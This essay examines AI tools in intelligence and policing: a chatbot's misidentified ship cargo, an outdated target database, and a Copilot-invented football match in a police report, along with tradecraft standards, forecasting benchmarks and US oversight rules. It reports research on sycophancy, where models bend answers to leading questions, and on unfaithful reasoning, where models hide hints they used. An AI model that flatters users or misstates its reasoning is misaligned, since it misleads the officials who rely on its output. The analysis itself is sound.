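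A search for such clues could be worthwhile even if it raised many false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of 13,000 targets, or 130, are sites that civilians have taken over. A program that flags 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would produce about 770 flags, of which roughly 124 would be right. Each false flag would lead only to a second look. If each look took two hours, reviewing the flagged sites would take about 1,500 hours, compared with 26,000 for the whole list. In the case of the ship, the same kind of false positive nearly led to an armed boarding because people treated it as a finding instead of a reason to look again.

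The pace of the war is a poor excuse for skipping the check. By the White House count that Klare cites, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Spending two hours checking each target would take 57 people working 12-hour shifts, a small number for an operation of this size. Finding people with the right skills may be harder. Shanahan described targeting as a moribund career field and said that he could barely fill targeting posts as early as 2017.

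### The match that never took place

The third case involves West Midlands Police, in England. Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The force prepared a report on the match's risks for the city's Safety Advisory Group, a council-led body that advises on public events. In October, the group decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend.

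The report mentioned an earlier match in Britain between Maccabi and West Ham United, on 9 November 2023, that never took place. West Ham played the Greek side Olympiacos at home that day. The false match came from Microsoft Copilot, a commercial chatbot.

The force's leaders took months to learn this. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first blamed social media trawling. In January 2026 he told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force didn't use AI and that somebody had found the match through a Google search. The following week he wrote to the committee that he had since learned the result came from Copilot.

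According to Guildford's evidence to the MPs, an officer first searched a system that football police across the country use for reports on past matches, and found nothing relevant. That was a strong sign that there had been no match, but the officer seems to have treated it as a gap to fill from the internet.

The officer, or anyone else who read the report before the decision, could have checked the fixture against either club's published results in about a minute, without a security clearance or any expertise. The mistake still reached a body that was deciding whether to exclude an entire group of supporters.

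The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, examined the case on behalf of the home secretary and found confirmation bias in the force, which had looked for evidence that supported a ban instead of following the evidence it had. It overstated the threat from the Maccabi supporters and understated the threat to them. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that the force's claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, including how many Dutch officers had to respond, were exaggerated or untrue.

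Copilot isn't known to have contributed to the Amsterdam claims, which mattered far more to the decision than the false claim about an old match. Without the chatbot, the report would have contained one fewer falsehood and would probably still have recommended the ban. The force has not published the officer's prompt or the sources Copilot displayed, so nobody outside the force can tell whether the chatbot invented the match or garbled a real page.

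### The tool, the data or the institution

| | Chinese ship | Minab | West Midlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error began | Chatbot's conclusion about the cargo, according to CNN's sources | Old entry in the target database | Copilot's answer about past matches |
| What failed to stop it | Analyst's check; recipients' trust in the report | Database updates; review before the strike | Officer's check; later readers of the report |
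| What exposed it | Closer look before the boarding | Inquiries after the deaths | Outside scrutiny after the ban |
| Likely without AI? | Possibly | Yes | That match, no; a misleading report, yes |

The tool made a mistake in two of the cases, but both times the agency turned its output into an official document without telling readers where the claim came from. An officer working without Copilot would be unlikely to invent a fixture with an opponent and a date. It is much easier to imagine a person misreading a manifest, as the *Yinhe* case shows. At Minab, people seem to have made the error and left it uncorrected for years, and AI may at most have helped move it to the top of a list.

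Whether anybody checked a fact had little to do with how easy it was to check. The football match was the simplest of the three to verify, but the error remained until after the decision. Officials caught the cargo error in time, even though it involved classified intercepts. Motive may explain the difference better. Cooke found that the West Midlands force wanted evidence for a ban, whereas the officers planning to board a Chinese ship had good reason to want the report to be sound before they went ahead.

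Errors were also harder to catch when people didn't know that AI was involved. The officials who stopped the boarding learned of the chatbot only when they examined the report closely, and a chief constable gave Parliament a wrong answer about his own force's use of AI. Experiments have found that people trust work less when its author admits to using AI. That penalizes honest analysts, but a little less trust would have been useful in these cases.

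Schuler adds that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output, and that units use different systems and safety procedures. A simple common rule could require a second person to open the original evidence for any claim that could start an operation, and sign that the evidence supports it. That would probably have caught an invented cargo, and certainly the football match. It would have helped at Minab only if the second person had looked at a recent picture instead of the database entry.

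### Why the cases can't give an error rate

Nobody has published counts of failures and uses, so one news story is consistent with very different error rates. Suppose analysts use AI to produce 100,000 reports a year, and one serious error becomes public. If half of all serious errors become public, there were about two, or one in every 50,000 reports. If one in a thousand becomes public, there were about 1,000, or one in every 100 reports.

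Secrecy hides some errors, and others, such as an intercept ranked too low, produce nothing that anyone would notice. Reports that nobody acts on also get little scrutiny. The known cases therefore greatly overrepresent false statements that had dramatic results.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because mistakes involving AI attract news coverage. Albergotti compares the rush to blame AI for Minab with the reaction to driverless cars. One accident led Uber to close its whole programme, although he thinks driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do. Old target data was a problem long before this war. In the mid-2010s, some American entries for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and few people outside the military heard about it.

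Public collections of incidents inherit these biases from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents and hazards from news articles. One entry, OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), has an AI-written summary covering new export controls and a remark by the CIA's director. According to the accompanying note, the article reports no actual harm. Tracking hazards is reasonable, but counting every entry as a failure would give a number that mostly measures what journalists wrote about.

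Politicians can overreach in the same way. IANS quotes the senators who asked for an inquiry as citing reports that targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs", but the two incidents they named involved only one targeting platform.

If an agency promises that a human will always catch the machine's mistakes, a single uncaught mistake refutes the promise. The West Midlands report documents one. But the cases can't show whether reviewers miss 1 percent of serious errors or 60 percent, so they can't replace the experiments on automation bias.

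### The incident data that would settle it

The most useful step would be a regular audit of finished reports chosen at random, including ones that nobody acted on. Each month, analysts who had no part in writing the reports would check them against the original evidence and record every serious error. They should audit reports written without AI in the same way, because the *Yinhe* case and the 2019 note suggest that the human error rate isn't close to zero. They would need about 2,300 reports of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 1 percent error rate from a 2 percent one. Analysts may use AI more for easy or rushed subjects, so the auditors would have to compare reports of similar difficulty.

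They should also sample what the tools discarded. Having people read a few hundred of the intercepts the software ranked lowest would give a first estimate of how much important material it misses. For targets, they should take a random sample of sites the military struck and record the date of the newest picture, any warning on the entry, who cleared it, and whether anyone did the optional vetting. That would show whether Minab was an isolated case or one of many strikes based on outdated information.

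Near misses need a separate reporting system, because random audits will rarely catch one. American aviation has had one since 1976. Pilots and controllers report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns, so the regulator that could punish them doesn't find out who they were. The reports are good for learning how errors happen, but NASA warns users not to calculate rates from them, since people choose what to report. An intelligence version should record the tool and its version, whether readers knew that AI had contributed, who caught the error, and how close it came to causing harm.

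Finally, agencies need to log how often people use each tool for each kind of task, which the software can do automatically. An inspector general could combine those counts with the audits to publish an error rate. If reports written with AI contained no more serious errors than other reports, and reviewers caught most of those errors before release, these three cases would be a weak reason to slow adoption. If errors were twice as common, or if reviewers usually found them only when somebody was about to act, an agency would have good reason to stop relying on the tool for that task until the agency had a better way to check its output.

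## Whether tool output meets the standards of an intelligence assessment

A report can mislead even when every fact in it is correct, if the facts don't support its conclusion. The chatbot that reportedly misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo may have made this kind of mistake, but too little about the case is public to tell.

### From "could serve" to "is supplying"

A cargo ship is sailing to a country that other governments suspect of building nuclear weapons. Its manifest lists 40 frequency converters for a textile firm. These devices control the speed of electric motors, including those in factory machine tools and in the centrifuges that can enrich uranium for bombs. An analyst gives the manifest to a chatbot, which answers that the ship is supplying a nuclear weapons programme.

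The manifest only lists a part that a weapons programme could use. Suppose 1,000 shipments of converters reach the country each year and five of them go to the weapons programme. All 1,000 manifests mention converters, so the entry doesn't help identify the five. The chance that this ship is supplying the programme is still 0.5 percent, which is too low for any term on the American agencies' scale.

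To get further, the analyst needs evidence that is more common with weapons shipments than with ordinary ones. Each row of this table adds one piece of evidence to those in the rows above.

| Evidence | How many times as common with weapons shipments | Chance that the ship is supplying the programme | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest lists converters | 1 | 0.5% | (below the scale) |
| Buyer registered as a company three months ago | 10 | 4.8% | almost no chance |
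| Converters run at the high frequencies centrifuges need | 8 | 29% | unlikely |
| Intercepted call arranges delivery to an enrichment contractor | 20 | 89% | very likely |

The multipliers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. It still shows how much the result depends on the call, the only direct evidence of the buyer's intent. A foreign service that wanted the ship stopped could have staged that call. If this possibility means such calls are only three times as common with weapons shipments as with other shipments, the chance of a weapons shipment drops from 89 to about 55 percent.

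The analyst also has to notice what evidence is missing. Perhaps nobody has checked whether the textile firm owns a mill. A chatbot that works from the documents it receives may never mention that gap.

In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) warns that people examine a tool's output less carefully when it matches what they expected. Ellison recommends asking whether the output could come from random error, a flaw in the method or deliberate falsification. Here, a translator may have confused two kinds of converter, the software may search only ships already under suspicion, or somebody may have forged the manifest.

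### McMahon's criteria

Gerald McMahon, a senior American intelligence analyst, made the first systematic attempt to work out what a tool must do to meet the tradecraft standards. His *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) covers two of the nine standards, keeping information apart from assumptions and weighing alternatives, because these seemed the easiest to test with a simple tool and a sample set of documents.

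For the first of these, McMahon wants the tool to cite documents that the analyst can open, mark exact quotations, and report facts before characterising them. If a surveillance team saw a suspect run red lights and drive the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should report that before it calls the driving evasive. It should also cite a source for the claim that such driving suggests an attempt to shake off surveillance. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. In the ship case, reporting the facts first would mean writing "40 frequency converters" instead of "centrifuge parts".

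For alternatives, the tool must offer plausible explanations, state the assumptions behind each, and say why they are less persuasive than the main judgement.

McMahon thinks tools may well be able to do all this but reports no test results. Two years later, no public study appears to have scored a current model on all nine standards. The evidence on individual standards comes mostly from other fields and from models that companies have since replaced, so the error rates below can help readers decide where to look for faults but shouldn't be quoted as rates for current products.

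### Sources and summaries

A chatbot can cite a source for every sentence, but the source may not support the sentence. In a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, Kevin Wu and colleagues checked the sources that seven language models gave for answers to medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30 percent of individual statements. Journalists assessed around 3,000 answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent.

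Researchers also make citation errors. Hannes Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined 28 studies of medical journals in 2015 and estimated that about 12 percent of references had a major error, such as failing to support the author's claim. This suggests the older chatbots cited less accurately than researchers, but the studies counted errors differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The first standard also requires judging how good a source is. A correct citation to the manifest doesn't show that the shipping agent who filled it in has lied about cargo before. A model can use that fact if the files it can search include it, but agencies often keep information about sources in separate compartments. The analyst may be able to ask a colleague who has access.

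AI summaries can make claims broader than their sources support. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared nearly 5,000 machine-written summaries of scientific texts with the originals in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). Most of the ten models tended to overgeneralize limited findings, and the worst three did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times as high for machine-written summaries as for human ones. Asking the models to be accurate did not fix the problem. A model that changes "these patients improved" to "patients improve" could also change "could be used in centrifuges" to "for use in centrifuges" in an intelligence report.

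### Stated uncertainty

Language models can give a probability as a number, a word or both. The numbers have been tested more than the words, because forecasting tournaments score them. A system that does well in those tournaments must be reasonably well calibrated on the kind of question the tournaments use.

The words models use to express probability are less reliable. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal, 2024) tested models on terms like those Sherman Kent studied. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assigned some terms about the same probability as people did but differed on others, and GPT-4 couldn't consistently choose the right term for a given statistical chance. An agency can avoid most of this problem by having the model give a number and using ordinary software to look up the matching term in ODNI's table.

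Showing the reader the number would be better still. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible had meant about 30 percent, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. ODNI's terms are much clearer, but they still cover wide ranges of probability.

A good assessment of the ship would explain its uncertainty by stating that the judgement depends on one telephone call that somebody might have staged. A model can write that sentence if it detects the dependence, and a tester could check for this by removing the call from the file and seeing whether the model's estimate falls.

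### Alternatives and logic

Of these tasks, language models are probably best at producing alternatives. Asked about the converters, a chatbot can quickly suggest a real textile mill, a missile factory, a middleman who plans to resell them, or a decoy shipment, while an analyst short of time might have stopped at two possibilities. Even with a long list, there is still the danger Pfaff describes, that the analyst won't think beyond what the machine suggests.

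Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, may be less of a problem among analysts than sellers sometimes suggest when they promise that software will cure it. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reviews earlier experiments that found little of this bias in British analysts. The reasoning of some of these analysts seemed more sophisticated than the structured technique they were supposed to follow.

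Language models are no longer obviously weak at logic in the narrow sense, either. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they can now solve important open problems in mathematics. A model that capable can avoid inferring "these converters are for an enrichment plant" from "enrichment plants use converters". Its errors are more likely to come from a false or missing premise.

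The reasoning an AI model writes out may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time. A reader of an AI-written assessment could likewise be checking an argument that didn't determine the conclusion. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that human explanations have this fault too. One way to test either kind of explanation is to change a piece of evidence and see whether the conclusion changes as the explanation implies it should.

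The remaining standards are easier to meet. Models write clearly, can draw a map or chart, and can address the reader's concerns if told who the reader is. To explain how a judgement has changed, a model needs the previous report. Without it, the model might completely reverse the earlier judgement and not mention the change.

### Scoring whole reports

A tool might pass each of these tests separately and still write a poor report. The closest published test of a complete analytic task is *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen et al., 2026), which is based on the daily work of computer security analysts who study hackers. The models sorted 488 articles by relevance, followed leads through 55 web pages, and drafted reports on who was behind an attack, with a stated level of confidence.

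The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports that no language model reached the quality that working analysts need. It contrasts this with an earlier test in which GPT-4o beat human experts on structured questions about the same subject. The review concludes that a test's design determines its result, which matters to anyone who buys a product because of its exam scores.

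The failing grade is less reliable than it appears. The review says analysts judged the output, but Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o score the passages on the attacker's identity and the cause of the breach. Under the same scoring, a more elaborate system built on the small model o3-mini often averaged above 4.5, apparently out of 5, for explaining causes. Both models are old. The test also covered only single models, not the AI agents that many agencies now want to buy.

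Human graders can also be unreliable. In Marcoci and colleagues' *Better Together* (2019), 15 trained raters scored 64 analytical reports with a rubric based on the tradecraft standards. Individual raters agreed poorly with each other, but averages over groups were reliable, and the study recommends at least three raters per report. If one rater's reliability is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard formula gives the average of three raters a reliability of 3 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.67. A single supervisor's judgment that a machine-written draft meets the standards is therefore weak evidence that it does.

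It is also uncertain whether meeting the standards makes a report more accurate. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that agencies never properly tested their norms of good tradecraft and that some of these norms could be making analysis worse. If this is right, a tool could follow the norms perfectly and produce worse analysis as a result. This is a good reason to measure accuracy directly whenever the outcome later becomes known.

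### Forecasts against the best humans

AI forecasting has improved so much in the past year that results from 2025 are badly misleading. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems, or "bots", answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters without seeing the professionals' answers. For each question, Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another, then compares the probability each team gave to what happened. A score of zero means a tie.

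| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about a quarter of 1 percent less. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the latest difference far too small to be statistically significant. His figures imply an uncertainty of about six points in either direction, so one side could still be moderately better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot over the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

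The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April 2026 the institute still ranked superforecasters ahead, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI systems would catch up in November. By July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

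Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their answers. It also criticizes the inclusion of easy questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its complaint about the old baseline is fair. The institute listed the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for this autumn. Good Judgment's other argument, that the Metaculus professionals always win by a large margin, stopped being true in 2026.

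A more serious objection for intelligence work is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current prediction-market price for half its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Without the price, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 on a scale where answering "50 percent" every time scores 50. With it they scored 68.1, and copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so this doesn't show that superforecasters are better than the models. But an intelligence question such as whether a textile firm is a front for a weapons programme has no market price to copy.

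The Metaculus results are stronger evidence of independent skill, although its bots can read news that quotes market odds. But the results come from specialised systems that run many searches and combine several models. In the spring, Metaculus also entered simpler bots, each with one model, a standard prompt and usually a news service, and none reached the top ten. An official who types a question into a chatbot is therefore unlikely to get forecasts as good as those of the top bots. The gap may soon shrink, since *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models only about six months behind specialised systems.

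Officials also ask conditional questions, which these tournaments mostly leave out, such as whether the weapons programme will find another supplier if the navy boards the ship. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. In November, experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best humans. The experts are now using a strategy game to study cause and effect, because they can go back, change one decision and see what happens.

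### How accurate intelligence analysts are

It would be unfair to demand that a tool match superforecasters if the analysts it might replace can't. The best public evidence on working analysts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. Their probabilities were also well calibrated, and when they were off, the analysts had mostly been too cautious.

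Some of these forecasts were easy. In Policy Options magazine, Mandel gives the example of a judgement that two countries were "very unlikely" to decide on an offensive war within six months. A forecaster with little knowledge would usually be right about that too, so the good score does not rule out poor warning of rare events, which governments worry about most.

These results still refute the idea that intelligence judgements are so poor that any decent model would improve on them. But they can't show whether the Canadian analysts were better than today's AI systems, because the two groups answered different questions. The analysts also had secret sources, while the AI systems had more recent news and competed against professionals who were probably better forecasters than the average analyst.

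### When the question suggests the answer

Tournament questions are neutral, but officials often ask questions that presume an answer. Someone who hopes to stop the ship might ask, "How is this shipment helping the weapons programme?", which assumes that the shipment is helping.

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with what its user seems to believe or want. It arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that a user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27 percent. When Aaron Fanous and colleagues objected to models' answers to mathematical and medical questions in a 2025 study, the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in about 15 percent of cases. More often, they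 changed a wrong answer to a correct one, so a model that ignored objections would also give bad advice.

Sycophancy threatens the requirement that analysis be objective because it makes a model's answers less informative. Suppose an official asks neutrally whether something is for weapons, and the model answers "yes" in 80 percent of cases where it is and 10 percent of cases where it isn't. If the odds were even beforehand, a "yes" raises the probability that it is for weapons to 89 percent. If a leading question changes those rates to 90 and 60 percent, a "yes" raises the probability only to 60 percent. The official sees the same confident paragraph either way and has no reason to discount it.

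Human analysts also face pressure to please. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence officers are learning to keep quiet because of firings and revoked security clearances. An analyst who fears being fired may be less objective than a chatbot. But when an agency produces an assessment, several people usually see the question and can object to its wording. An official who uses a chatbot alone gets no such objection, and nobody else may ever learn how the question was phrased.

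Simple software can partly remedy this by rewording the official's question neutrally, or by asking it both ways and warning the user if the answers differ. An agency could measure the problem by giving a model a few hundred questions with known answers, each in three versions: one neutral, one hinting at the right answer and one hinting at the wrong one.

### Products with no human involvement

In June 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the agency was sending out some intelligence products that had "not been touched by human hands". According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*, these products carry a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth believed NGA was the first American intelligence agency to do this routinely,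 and wanted readers, up to the president, to know what they were looking at.

The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. This matters because software that only distributes an analyst's identification of a ship could delay or misdirect the report, while software that makes the identification could get the ship wrong. NGA generates the label automatically and declined to release an example, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes an error rate. Without one, readers would know that the software can make mistakes but couldn't judge how likely they are.

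Most of these products are probably not assessments. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes its Maven software as detecting, identifying and characterising objects in images and video. "A ship of this type was at this pier at 6:40" is a report of an observation, and a tester can check thousands of such reports. The report becomes part of an assessment when someone explains why the ship was there.

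Someone outside NGA can take that step, such as a commander who sees a machine-made picture of missile launchers leaving their base and concludes that an attack is coming. The picture shows only that the launchers left, and nobody has considered whether they left for an exercise. Whitworth seemed aware of this problem, since he named targeting, warning and navigation as work where a human may need to double-check.

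McMahon raises the problem that analysts may not know that AI produced the findings they rely on. The label helps with this, but only while it stays attached. If an analyst copies "ship at pier, 6:40" into a longer report without the border, the next reader will assume that a person looked at the picture.

### Skill and responsibility

There is good evidence that judgement is a skill that can be scored. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others, which luck alone wouldn't produce. People did better if they were open-minded, knew more about politics, had training in probability or had a team to argue with. If scores can identify good human forecasters, an AI tool's scores should also be some evidence of how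 well it forecasts.

Testers can score most of the skills that defenders of human judgement say an analyst needs beyond assigning probabilities. These skills are deciding what to ask, noticing a missing document, doubting a convenient source and resisting a leading question. A tester can remove the document, plant a false source and slant the question, then count how often a person or a program notices.

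Some losses in the quality of analysis would take years to show. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital systems that reward speed and easy reading can gradually erode deeper understanding, rarely causing an immediate error. One good score wouldn't rule that out, so an agency would have to test its analysts every year, including on work without the tool. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier sees a greater danger in failing to adapt, and warns that agencies may become obsolete if they don't remake their methods around the new software. Annual scores would help decide between these two fears, since both are predictions about the quality of analysis.

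Scores can't measure responsibility, because it isn't a property of the text. If a person and a program wrote identical assessments of the converters, both would earn the same marks, but the president could hold only the person to account. McMahon wants to write the analyst's responsibility into the tradecraft directive. Under the proposed wording, analysts who use generative AI must rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

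A supervisor can enforce the duty to explain by questioning the analyst about the ship without the chatbot open. The duty to rely on independent judgement is much harder to enforce, and it could do harm. If an analyst estimates the chance at 70 percent, and a tested tool with a better record on such questions gives 30 percent, the analyst should give the tool's figure serious weight. The analyst can answer for that decision as a doctor answers for trusting a blood test.

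An agency should use a tool's scores to decide how much weight to give its estimate, and a named person should answer for how the agency used that estimate. The agency should still have a responsible person when the tool scores well, and should keep scoring the tool even when someone has signed off on its use.

### The comparison that would settle the first claim

An agency could find out whether scores measure intelligence judgement by running a tournament on its own questions. For a year, one group of analysts would work without AI, a current AI system would work alone, and a second group of analysts would use the system as an aid. All three would have the same classified files and would seal a dated probability for each question before the outcome was known. The questions should be about unresolved events, because a model may have read about past ones in training. Some should be conditional,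 and some should come in versions worded to suggest an answer.

The agency would need about 800 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 0.01 between two sides' Brier scores, if the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. The Canadian study had nearly twice that many forecasts. The agency should report results for rare events separately, because good scores on hundreds of easy questions about wars that don't start would otherwise hide a failure to foresee a war.

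Many questions, like the purpose of the converters, may never get a clear answer. For those, the agency could build practice files from old cases it eventually solved, changing names and details so that a model can't recognise the cases. Some files would contain a forged document or lack an important one. At least three raters would score each report against the tradecraft standards without knowing whether a person or a program had written it.

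If judgement is a scorable skill, the analysts and systems that do best in the first half of the year should also do best in the second. If they don't, the scores mostly reflect luck, and an agency shouldn't use them to choose between people and software. If they do, and the AI system also matches the analysts on conditional questions, leading questions and files that contain deception, there would be little reason to think its assessments were worse than theirs. If it matches them only on neutral questions about public events, the agency could use it for those and leave the question of what the ship is doing to people who have shown they answer such questions better.

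## Whether rules and oversight bodies make agencies verify

Any agency could run these tests now, but whether it is required to run them depends on the agency, what the tool does and which network the tool runs on.

### What civilian agencies must prove

The main rule for civilian agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually called M-25-21. The memo's strictest requirements apply to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects things like people's rights, health, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects and enforcing sanctions or controls on shipping.

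Before deploying such a tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. It must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on the public. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply.

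OMB requires a test but sets no pass mark. An agency could find that a tool is wrong 20 percent of the time, record the result, and have an official accept the risk. Some flexibility makes sense, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting mail would be unacceptable for identifying suspects. But OMB could have required each agency to choose its own maximum error rate before seeing the results.

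An agency can also avoid the test in several ways. It can decide that the AI only contributes to a decision and isn't a principal basis for it. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive any of the requirements for a particular tool, after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. These controls are reasonable, but OMB also gives chief AI officers the job of promoting AI, so the officer who can excuse a tool from testing has a professional interest in getting it deployed.

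The companion rule on purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, comes closer to requiring verified accuracy. Contracts must let the agency regularly evaluate a tool on data that it chooses, that resembles its real work, and that the seller shouldn't be able to see. They can't forbid the agency to share test results internally. The rule covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and later extensions of older ones.

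Agencies may still let the seller run the test if they watch closely and get detailed results. M-25-21 suggests giving the seller the evaluation data when the agency can't access the model. An agency that does this can't safely reuse the questions, because the seller could train the next version on them. M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. This exclusion might or might not cover a chatbot inside an office suite.

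Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, contracts for language models must require the models to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking," which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test scores, user guides, and a way to report bad answers, but the scores are the seller's own. All models are sometimes wrong, so none would meet the truth-seeking requirement if it were read literally, and the memo doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

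M-26-04 is in force. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) cited it in instructions on the department's own purchasing. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### What replaced Biden's rules for intelligence and defence

None of the three memoranda covers national security systems. This legal category includes computer systems used for intelligence work, military command and handling classified information, but not routine office systems such as payroll. M-25-22 also exempts the intelligence agencies entirely, and M-25-21 exempts them from its requirements for high-impact AI, though OMB encourages them to follow those requirements.

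President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, was supposed to fill this gap. The memorandum and its accompanying framework required national-security agencies to assess the risks of high-impact tools, test them in realistic conditions, monitor them and keep an annual inventory. The framework also banned some uses, such as distributing an intelligence report based solely on AI output without warning readers that it was.

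President Trump revoked the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The three senators who asked for investigations blamed the revocation, but the two failures they cited happened earlier in the year. Biden's rules, including those on testing, were formally still in force then and did not prevent the failures, although agencies may already have stopped taking the rules seriously.

Trump's revocation took effect immediately, but the replacement was due 90 days later, in early September. The White House text assigns it to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these networks. They were to write a policy on AI use that includes reporting requirements and matches M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the committee was just being revived.

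By early December, nobody had publicly reported that the policy had been issued. It may be late, or it may have been issued in classified form. The standard test methods, due in early October, could also stay secret, because Trump ordered officials to publish them only "where appropriate".

Several older rules still apply. Directive 203 covers the finished assessment, whichever tools the analyst used, but doesn't require anyone to measure a tool's error rate. OMB points national-security agencies to the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI and to ODNI's ethics principles, which are general. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as ABC News quotes it, but covers only weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Hegseth's Barrier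 Removal Board can't waive that requirement because it is statutory, but the framework isn't due until 2027.

The result is odd. Suppose three officials give the same cargo manifest to the same chatbot.

| Who asks, and why | Must the agency test the tool first? |
|---|---|
| A customs officer deciding whether to hold the cargo under sanctions | Yes, unless the use is a pilot, has a waiver, or the answer isn't a principal basis for the decision |
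| A Pentagon clerk arranging payment for freight | Probably not, although the contract should allow testing |
| An intelligence analyst working on a classified network | No published rule appears to require it |

The customs officer's mistake might delay a shipment of machine parts. The analyst's mistake might send armed troops aboard a ship.

### Britain and the European Union

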